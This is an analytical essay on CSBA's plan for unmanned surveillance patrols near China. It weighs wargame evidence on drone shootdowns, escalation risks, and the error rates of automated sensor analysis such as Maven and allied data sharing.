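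Counts of MQ-9 Reapers lost in the 2026 war with Iran rose as the war went on. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *MQ-9s Over Iran* put the number at about 10 in March, when the aircraft were still flying many orbits over the country. The total of 24 given earlier is also a partial count. By October, the Congressional Research Service had counted 81 American aircraft of all types lost or damaged, according to Scanlon's *US aircraft lost or damaged in Iran war nearly doubles* (2026). Army Recognition's *U.S. Military Records 81 Aircraft Lost or Damaged in Iran War* (2026) reports that 45 of them were MQ-9s.

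Iran shot down only some of the lost Reapers in flight. Incoming fire destroyed others on the ground, according to ABC News' *More than a dozen $16M Reaper drones have been destroyed* (2026). An American official told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) that others crashed after their operators lost the communications link. The Inquirer put the potential cost of the lost Reapers at more than $1.3 billion.

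These aircraft were taking part in a war, and many carried missiles, so their losses reveal little about what an attack on an unarmed patrol would signal in peacetime. They do show that the United States will accept many unmanned losses and keep flying, and that even a fairly weak air defense can quickly deplete a fleet of Reapers.

### The wargame experiments

Erik Lin-Greenberg, a political scientist at MIT and an Air Force reserve officer, designed wargames to compare responses to the loss of crewed and unmanned aircraft, and ran them in fall 2017 at MIT Lincoln Laboratory and Harvard (Lin-Greenberg 2019, *Game of Drones*). He randomly assigned 28 people with military experience to seven teams, each playing an American military planning cell. In the scenario, a fictional country called Katunia shoots down an unarmed American reconnaissance aircraft in the airspace of a neighboring American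 ally. Four teams learned that the aircraft was an MQ-1 Predator drone. Three learned that it was a crewed MC-12 and that all four people aboard had died. The scenario was otherwise the same, and each team had 30 minutes to recommend a response.

| What the teams did or discussed | Drone lost (4 teams) | Crewed aircraft lost (3 teams) |
|---|---|---|
| Recommended military strikes | 0 | 3 |
| Planned a military operation to recover remains or deal with wreckage | 1, only "if easy" | 2 |
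| Worried about unwanted escalation | 4 | 2 |
| Worried about looking weak | 3 | 2 |
| Wanted to punish Katunia | 0 | 2 |

Seven teams are too few for statistical conclusions, so Lin-Greenberg also surveyed 158 American military officers. They chose among five responses, from no action to an airstrike on the missile site. On average, they chose milder responses to the loss of a drone than to the loss of a crewed aircraft, even when the pilot survived, so the difference is not entirely due to someone dying.

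One drone team moved later reconnaissance flights farther from the border, as the United States did over the Black Sea. Another planned to send fighter escorts with future drones and threatened to strike if there was another attack. Escorts might protect the patrols CSBA proposes, but they would put pilots back at risk and make the patrols much more expensive.

Lin-Greenberg noted that CSBA's argument does not fully explain how losing drones on these patrols would affect escalation. His results support the view that one loss is unlikely to lead to war, but the participants in his study were American and made recommendations about a single imaginary incident. He warned that repeated attacks could provoke stronger responses, especially from a country with few drones to lose. The United States could reach that point after only a few Triton losses, because the Navy now plans to buy so few of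 them.

In a survey reported in Lin-Greenberg's 2025 book, *The Remote Revolution*, officers were five times more likely to shoot down an unmanned Iranian Shahed 129 than an equally threatening crewed Su-25, according to a review by Alnajar. Lin-Greenberg calls the wider problem a moral hazard because leaders who see drones as cheap may enter more confrontations, according to MIT News' *How drones are altering contemporary warfare*.

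Alnajar objects that the book studies incidents one at a time and never works out whether more frequent but milder clashes produce less violence overall. The same question applies to patrols that would fly every day for years. If removing the crew made shootdowns five times as common, each one would have to be less than a fifth as likely to start a war for the total risk to fall. The wargames suggest a large drop in the risk from each incident, but they cannot establish that it is large enough to offset more frequent shootdowns.

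Sending an unmanned aircraft may also signal less commitment. In related games, some participants preferred a crewed bomber to an unmanned one because it showed "skin in the game," according to Military Times' *Will the rise of drone warfare unintentionally drag the world into more* (2019). Many teams asked to send both. This is a reason to combine the drones CSBA proposes with crewed P-8 patrol planes or ships, at least where the United States wants to show that it would fight.

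### Warning at the start of a crisis

Mahnken and colleagues conceded that the unmanned aircraft lack the defenses to survive an enemy attack. Their main answer was to use the aircraft before a war, but they also suggested adding electronic warfare equipment or active defenses, which would raise the price and make the patrols look less harmless.

The losses over Iran support the objection. The 45 Reapers lost there are nearly twice the 24, including the reserve, that the plan assigned to the whole Western Pacific, and China's air defenses are much stronger than Iran's. But peacetime patrols could still provide months or years of useful surveillance, so the losses do not refute CSBA's answer. The harder case is a crisis in which war seems likely but has not begun, when warning is most valuable.

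American commanders would then have to decide whether to leave the aircraft in place. Withdrawing them would save them but end much of the close surveillance of the Taiwan Strait. Beijing might also interpret the withdrawal as preparation for American strikes. If the aircraft stayed, China could choose when to destroy them, and it would have a reason to wait because shooting down several at once would raise the alarm. The patrols would therefore most likely observe forces gathering over days or weeks, then be lost in the final hours before an attack. Those early observations could help leaders decide whether to mobilize, but the likely loss of the aircraft weakens CSBA's promise of live information during an attack.

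China could also interfere in ways that are harder to attribute than a missile strike. According to Mahnken and colleagues, a Reaper that loses its command link can continue on a preset route and return to base, but the crashes in the Iran war show that this does not always work. Defence Industry Europe reports that the American military loses three or four Reapers a year to accidents, weather and communications failures. If China jammed a link and the aircraft fell into the sea, American officials might need days to rule out an accident, and they might have no video to release.

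The plan's reserve of 18 aircraft could replace some early losses if their bases remained usable. The 2021 follow-up offers a better remedy by adding satellites, balloons, ocean buoys and unmanned boats, so that losing the aircraft would not end all surveillance. However, many of these sensors would be less visible to China than aircraft.

### Watching missiles that may be nuclear

The first warning sign listed in the 2020 report is DF-21 and DF-26 missiles leaving their peacetime garrisons. The report describes both as anti-ship ballistic missiles, but each name covers several versions. The DF-21C, for land targets, and the DF-21D, for ships, carry conventional warheads. The DF-21A carries a nuclear warhead, although China has been replacing its nuclear DF-21s with newer missiles. The DF-26, which can reach Guam, can carry either kind of warhead, and the Pentagon has reported that crews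 can swap them quickly.

A radar image of a DF-26 launcher leaving its base would not show whether its missile carried a nuclear or conventional warhead. American analysts could misread preparations for a conventional attack as a nuclear alert, or the reverse. If American aircraft seemed to be tracking DF-26 launchers, Chinese leaders might wrongly fear that the United States was preparing to destroy part of China's nuclear force.

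Caitlin Talmadge argued in *Would China Go Nuclear?* (2017) that a conventional American campaign could create this kind of fear by threatening China's nuclear forces along with its conventional ones. James Acton's *Escalation through Entanglement* (2018) makes a related argument about command systems that serve both nuclear and conventional weapons. An attack meant to win a conventional war could look like the start of a nuclear one. Both papers mainly concern attacks, and watching a launcher is much less threatening than bombing it. But surveillance is also needed to find targets, and Mahnken and colleagues list strikes among the missions that the Triton's sensors support.

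The patrols might not see many of these launchers anyway. South Korea expected its Global Hawks to see about 200 kilometers into North Korea from the border, but one known DF-26 base, at Xinyang in Henan province, is more than 400 kilometers from the sea. The 2020 report acknowledges that satellites or stealthy aircraft are better suited to watching areas deep inside China. Aircraft offshore could still detect launchers that moved toward the coast. The United States could reduce the nuclear risk by focusing the patrols on ports and ships and leaving inland missile bases to satellites, which China already expects to pass overhead.

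### How China may read the patrols

In the 2021 follow-up, Mahnken and colleagues argued that watching areas outside China's territory signals less hostile intent than deploying new offensive weapons. They acknowledged that China might portray the patrols as preparation for an attack, but thought an escalating spiral was unlikely. They wrote that the United States and China already watched each other extensively and that this "has not consistently led to escalation."

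Two past incidents broadly support CSBA's argument that disputes over unmanned systems are easier to settle. In 2001 a Chinese fighter collided with a crewed American EP-3 surveillance plane near Hainan. The Chinese pilot died, and China held the 24 Americans for 11 days. In 2016 the Chinese navy seized an American underwater drone near the Philippines and returned it five days later. The second dispute was much easier to resolve. But neither case shows how China would react to a larger, permanent surveillance network whose findings are meant to be made public.

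The follow-up's distinction between watching a country's territory and watching the seas around it is also less clear in practice. The aircraft would stay outside Chinese airspace, but their coastal patrols are meant to observe Chinese ports and military bases. China objects to foreign military surveillance in its exclusive economic zone, which extends up to 200 nautical miles from its coast, while the United States and most other countries regard such flights as lawful. China may therefore see an aircraft as an intruder even when the United States considers it to be in international airspace.

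In May 2026 the Chinese military's newspaper, *PLA Daily*, called Japan's plan to deploy drones on its southwestern islands near Taiwan a "dangerous gamble," according to *Why does the PLA object to Japan's drone plans* (Zheng, 2026). The newspaper described the equipment as a spear disguised as a shield. The drones would have a range of more than 1,000 kilometers, and Japan could combine them with Tomahawk and other long-range missiles. The objection therefore concerned more than surveillance, which fits CSBA's view that weapons are more threatening than sensors. But American patrols would also operate alongside long-range missiles, and the MQ-9 can carry weapons. Chinese officers watching one on radar could not easily tell whether it was armed.

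China now flies similar patrols. On November 13, 2026, the Chinese military released video of what it called "deterrence patrols" by WZ-7 high-altitude reconnaissance drones over Scarborough Shoal, which China calls Huangyan Dao. China Military Online's *WZ-7 Drones Conduct Deterrence Patrols over Huangyan Dao* (2026) gives no dates for the flights. China controls the shoal and the Philippines also claims it, so the patrols assert sovereignty as well as gather information. Still, Beijing evidently sees some deterrent value in flying large unmanned aircraft and publicizing the flights.

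China could lose its own drones on these flights if shooting down drones becomes normal. The flights also create more chances for a clash, because Manila could treat a Chinese drone over the shoal as a violation of its airspace. Beijing might regard shooting down the drone as an act of war. A Chinese defense ministry spokesman warned in 2013 that China would do so when Japan was considering shooting down foreign drones that entered Japanese airspace.

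## Automated analysis of the sensor data and its errors

The patrols would collect more video and radar data than people could examine, so the plans in both CSBA publications rely on software to sort it. In the 2020 report, Mahnken and colleagues described aircraft that crews fly remotely and software that would "identify objects and events of interest" in the data. They did not propose letting machines decide to use force. They said little about what would happen when the software made mistakes, and their budget left out the cost of processing the data.

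The 2021 follow-up gives software a much larger role. Mahnken and colleagues proposed using it for collection, which includes deciding where to point the sensors, and for processing recordings into material that analysts can use. People were doing much of this work by hand, and the process already produced errors. Many managers tracked surveillance requests in spreadsheets that they emailed daily to hundreds or even thousands of people, and one wrong keystroke could send a sensor to the wrong target. Analysts who watched several video feeds at once sometimes struggled to remember what they were looking for in each.

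Under the follow-up's plan, software could redirect a sensor toward something unusual without waiting for a person. It could also filter data aboard the aircraft. In 2020 General Atomics flew a Reaper with a computing pod called Agile Condor, which classifies objects in flight and transmits only what its algorithm rates as relevant. This saves bandwidth and spares analysts from watching hours of footage of empty ocean. Automation would also reduce the number of crews needed. Mahnken and colleagues cited reports that one ground crew could already run five orbits at once. At that ratio, and ignoring differences between aircraft types, two crews on duty could handle all seven standing orbits in the Western Pacific.

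The follow-up's best real example of one sensor directing another comes from the Himalayas. Around the time of a deadly clash between Indian and Chinese troops in June 2020, HawkEye 360 satellites detected radio signals typical of Chinese forces in the Galwan Valley. That detection guided a Planet Labs satellite, which photographed newly arrived armored vehicles and artillery. But the border crisis had already drawn attention to the valley, while software monitoring the South China Sea would have to find an unusual ship without a crisis to indicate where to look.

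### The merchant ship example

The follow-up describes how the software might handle a merchant ship that an unmanned aircraft spots on a routine patrol. The table's last column adds what could go wrong.

| Step | What the software does | Possible error |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Classifies the vessel as a particular class of ship | Every later step starts from the wrong class |
| 2 | Compares it with past traffic of that class in that area and season | A suspicious ship looks normal, or a normal one looks suspicious |
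| 3 | If the ship looks unusual, points a sensor at it to identify the individual vessel | The sensor turns away from something more important, or the software picks the wrong vessel |
| 4 | Looks up the vessel's port visits, routes and any earlier reports | The history belongs to another ship |
| 5 | Alerts an analyst and delivers the research | The analyst starts from a false account |

A person is involved only at the last step, when an analyst receives the software's alerts. The analyst can correct a mistaken alert about an ordinary ship, but if the software mistakes a suspicious ship for an ordinary one, the process stops at the second step and nobody learns of the error. Even a correct classification can leave a suspicious ship unreported, because many vessels in China's maritime militia are fishing boats, and a search of past traffic would show that fishing boats are common.

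Filtering data aboard the aircraft makes such errors harder to find, because the original image may never be sent to the ground. Mahnken and colleagues mentioned sensors that can select which data to transmit and which to store. Analysts could use the stored data to reconstruct events after a surprise, which could help them identify who was responsible but would be too late to provide warning.

In another example from the follow-up, analysts are involved sooner. Software detects a vessel unusually close to an island, notifies analysts and may request another look. The vessel could be a fishing boat or a Chinese ship on reconnaissance, and the analysts can consider both possibilities before the software has compiled evidence for either.

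### Why most alerts could be false

Ships that matter are rare, so even accurate software can produce mostly false alerts. As an illustration, with numbers that do not come from CSBA, suppose the network tracks 10,000 vessels a day, of which 5 matter. Software that catches 95 percent of those 5 and wrongly flags 1 percent of the others would produce about 5 true alerts and 100 false ones.

If a share *r* of vessels matter, and the software catches a share *d* of those and wrongly flags a share *f* of the others, then the share of alerts that are true is *dr* / (*dr* + *f*(1 − *r*)). Here *r* is 0.0005, so this share depends heavily on *f*.

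| Vessels that matter: share caught | Other vessels: share flagged | True alerts a day | False alerts a day | Share of alerts that are true | Missed a day |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 1% | 4.75 | 100 | 5% | 0.25 |
| 95% | 0.1% | 4.75 | 10 | 32% | 0.25 |
| 70% | 0.1% | 3.5 | 10 | 26% | 1.5 |

If an analyst needs 15 minutes to check an alert, the software in the first row creates about 26 hours of work a day, compared with less than 4 hours for the software in the second. The third row shows a common trade-off, in which software that flags only the clearest cases produces fewer false alerts but misses more of the vessels that matter.

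These errors would do less harm to warning of an invasion than to detection of gray-zone activity. An invasion would involve many ships and the other preparations that CSBA listed, so analysts could miss several vessels and still notice the pattern. A gray-zone operation may involve a single boat landing people on a disputed island, so a miss small enough to be tolerated under the standard of effective detection can still matter.

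### Maven and the accuracy of image analysis

The American military now uses this kind of software on a large scale. CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* traces the main system to Project Maven, which the Pentagon began in 2017. The project's staff first labeled more than 150,000 images by hand to train software for use against the Islamic State. According to Lawfare, Google, an early partner, withdrew after its employees protested, though its algorithms supported the project in Afghanistan until the contract ended in 2019. Early users viewed the software's detections on the systems they already had for drone video. The data company Palantir then built a dedicated platform, which became the Maven Smart System.

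Maven's models classify objects in radar data, video and satellite images and give each possible detection a confidence score, according to Vision of Humanity's *How AI is rewriting the rules of modern warfare*. The score usually applies to the type of object, so a 90 percent score that a vessel is a trawler does not measure how likely the trawler is to be working for the Chinese military.

A Pentagon official said in September 2026 that more than 100,000 personnel use the Maven Smart System (Harper, 2026, *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System*). *Maven is becoming the Pentagon's everything app* (Croxton, 2026) reports that it has replaced "six, eight, ten" older systems for analyzing data. The U.S. Coast Guard also plans to adopt it (Harper, 2026, *Coast Guard's updated Force Design plan includes Maven Smart System*). By mid-2025, the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, which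 analyzes satellite images for the military, had stored a billion detections made by its software, according to Hvylya's *130 sites, 1 billion detections*. If 1 percent of those detections were wrong, there would be 10 million errors.

In tests that became public in 2024, Maven correctly identified objects about 60 percent of the time, compared with 84 percent for human analysts in the Army's 18th Airborne Corps. Its training images were mostly of deserts, and it did worse in other terrain. Newer models are probably much better, but the results still raise a concern about CSBA's plan. Software trained for one setting may perform badly in another, and the Western Pacific looks very different from the places where Maven was first used.

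### What errors could do in a crisis

Opponents can try to deceive software that they know is analyzing sensor data. Large ships broadcast their identity and position through the automatic identification system (AIS), and the follow-up suggests comparing these broadcasts with radar. In June 2021, false AIS data showed a British and a Dutch warship approaching the Russian naval base at Sevastopol, while a live webcam showed both ships in port in Odesa. An error rate measured on ordinary traffic is weak evidence of how software will handle such deliberate deception.

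People can also trust alerts too much, or stop paying attention when most are false. In 1983 a Soviet satellite system reported incoming American missiles. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, correctly judged it a false alarm, partly because he knew that a real attack would have involved far more missiles. The system did not take this into account. An analyst tracking ships needs similar knowledge and time to apply it.

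Faster processing could deliver a warning hours earlier, but leaders lose that time if they treat an earlier alert as a reason to respond sooner. A false warning could lead Taiwan to mobilize, and Beijing might respond with real preparations.

Errors pose a further risk to CSBA's plan because it depends on publicity. If the United States accused China of sending a militia vessel to a reef, and the vessel turned out to be an ordinary Vietnamese fishing boat, China could cite the mistake whenever Washington published evidence again. Governments should therefore have people check the images, release those images to the public, and never base an accusation on the software's label alone. Checking would delay publication, but usually by much less time than a government needs to decide on a response.

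### Wargames with thinking machines

In *Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* (2020), Yuna Huh Wong and colleagues at RAND, an American research organization, reported on a wargame about how AI might affect a crisis. The game was set in a future East Asia where China, the United States, Japan and South Korea had deployed many autonomous systems. The Tokyo-based Sasakawa Peace Foundation published an account of the moves.

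China's side left many decisions to AI. On its AI's advice, it sent one destroyer to blockade one Japanese port, which bewildered the American side. After the blockade failed, China began submarine attacks and sank an uncrewed Japanese cargo ship. It then shot down unmanned aircraft that were hunting its submarines. The United States and Japan responded by sinking a crewed Chinese submarine, which caused the first deaths in the game. China fired missiles at the American and Japanese fleets and declared victory after they withdrew. The American players said they would have considered attacking Chinese aircraft carriers if the game had continued.

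RAND concluded that the speed of autonomous systems had led to inadvertent escalation, and that machines would probably be worse than people at understanding signals, especially attempts to calm a crisis. But in the moves the Sasakawa Peace Foundation describes, speed seems less important than confusion about what China's AI intended and the belief that sinking or shooting down unmanned craft carried little risk.

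The game offers some support for CSBA's approach. Escalation seemed least likely when people made the decisions and machines faced the danger. The patrols would work roughly this way, as the American and Japanese side did in the game, but that side also lost the initiative to China. Automated filtering complicates the comparison, because people who rely on software to select what they see are not deciding entirely on their own. The evidence also comes from one game, whose players were imagining technology that did not yet exist.

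Later experiments had mixed results. In 2023 CSIS's *Algorithmic Stability* used randomized crisis games to test how players respond to uncertainty about a rival's use of AI, and found that different levels of AI had no observable effect on strategy. *Human vs. Machine* (2024) compared 107 national security experts with language models in a fictional crisis between the United States and China. The models broadly agreed with the experts but differed significantly in some of their choices. Those models are now well out of date. In September 2026 War on the Rocks' *When the world's at stake* called for a scientific program to calibrate AI players and "move beyond anecdote."

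A separate RAND study for the U.S. Air Force found that a single technology rarely causes deterrence to fail. The danger is greatest when several technologies together worsen familiar problems, such as misperception. For the patrols, this suggests that a false alert would be most dangerous when jamming had cut the link to the aircraft that could check it.

### Sharing data, and errors, among allies

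Mahnken and colleagues compared their plan for sharing data to a neighborhood watch. Regional fusion centers would combine information from military sensors, coast guards, commercial satellites and local reports, then give members a common picture. An illustrative map shows twelve centers, from New Delhi to Tokyo. India, Malaysia and Singapore had recently opened or expanded such centers for maritime security. A new task force, modeled on an American one in Key West, Florida, would help them work together, and each country would remain responsible for its own response.

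At a minimum, members would share information about ordinary shipping and economic activity, safety and the environment, and crime. The list does not include military movements, although in the follow-up's sample crisis the center in Vietnam tracks a Chinese amphibious group. The short list could make it easier for cautious governments to join, but information about military movements matters most for deterring an invasion.

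Sharing could catch errors or spread them. The software in the earlier example produces about 5 true alerts and 100 false ones a day. If a second center checked each alert with its own sensors, confirming 95 percent of the true ones and wrongly confirming 5 percent of the false ones, about 5 false alerts would remain and nearly half of the confirmed alerts would be true. If the second center instead ran the same software on the same data, it would confirm all 100 false alerts, and leaders would see two centers in agreement. The webcam in Odesa exposed the false tracks because it did not depend on AIS.

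The follow-up suggests that software could remove identifying details from shared data to hide its source from some users, while keeping some of those details for anyone who needs to ask. This protects secret sources but makes it easier for a center to mistake two copies of one report for separate reports, so each item should carry at least a code showing whether it shares an origin with another.

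NATO has gone furthest toward a common system. Its version of Maven reached full operational capability on June 22, 2026, with approval for use on classified networks, according to *Maven Smart System achieves full operating capability with NATO* (Rozouvan, 2026). Hvylya reports that ten member countries were considering buying Maven for their own forces. A common platform makes sharing much easier, but allies that all depend on the same models could make the same mistakes.

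Asian countries share some surveillance data, but their arrangements are narrower than the open regional network that CSBA proposed. In November 2022 the United States and Japan opened a joint cell at Yokota Air Base, near Tokyo, to analyze information from both countries' aircraft and ships, including American MQ-9s. The Quad (the United States, Japan, India and Australia) announced a program in 2022 to give smaller countries commercial satellite data on ships.

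### The work left for analysts

Mahnken and colleagues wrote that human analysts will always keep the "central role" in work that requires ethical judgment or conclusions from complicated evidence. They cited an estimate that AI could save each analyst up to 364 hours a year, or about 45 working days, and suggested using the time for training or for data that nobody currently examines. But they also wrote that the software could reduce the number of analysts required. Analysts can keep a central role only if most of the time saved goes back into their work. If the military cuts staff instead, the remaining analysts may spend their days clearing alerts.

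Checking the vessels that the software does not flag would take many people. In the earlier example, the software leaves about 9,900 vessels unflagged each day and misses one that matters every four days. Analysts who reviewed a random 1 percent of the unflagged vessels would look at 99 a day, which would take about 25 hours of work at 15 minutes each. On average, they would find a missed vessel once every 400 days.

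Staged tests would be a cheaper way to measure how much the software misses. Allied ships could imitate suspicious behavior without warning the analysts, and the network's managers could count how many of the ships the software flagged. The same tests would show whether one crew supervising five orbits notices as much as five separate crews. The follow-up recommends using existing aircraft to try out new technology under real conditions, so these tests would fit its plan. The tests would also require the military to keep enough crews and analysts to act on the results.
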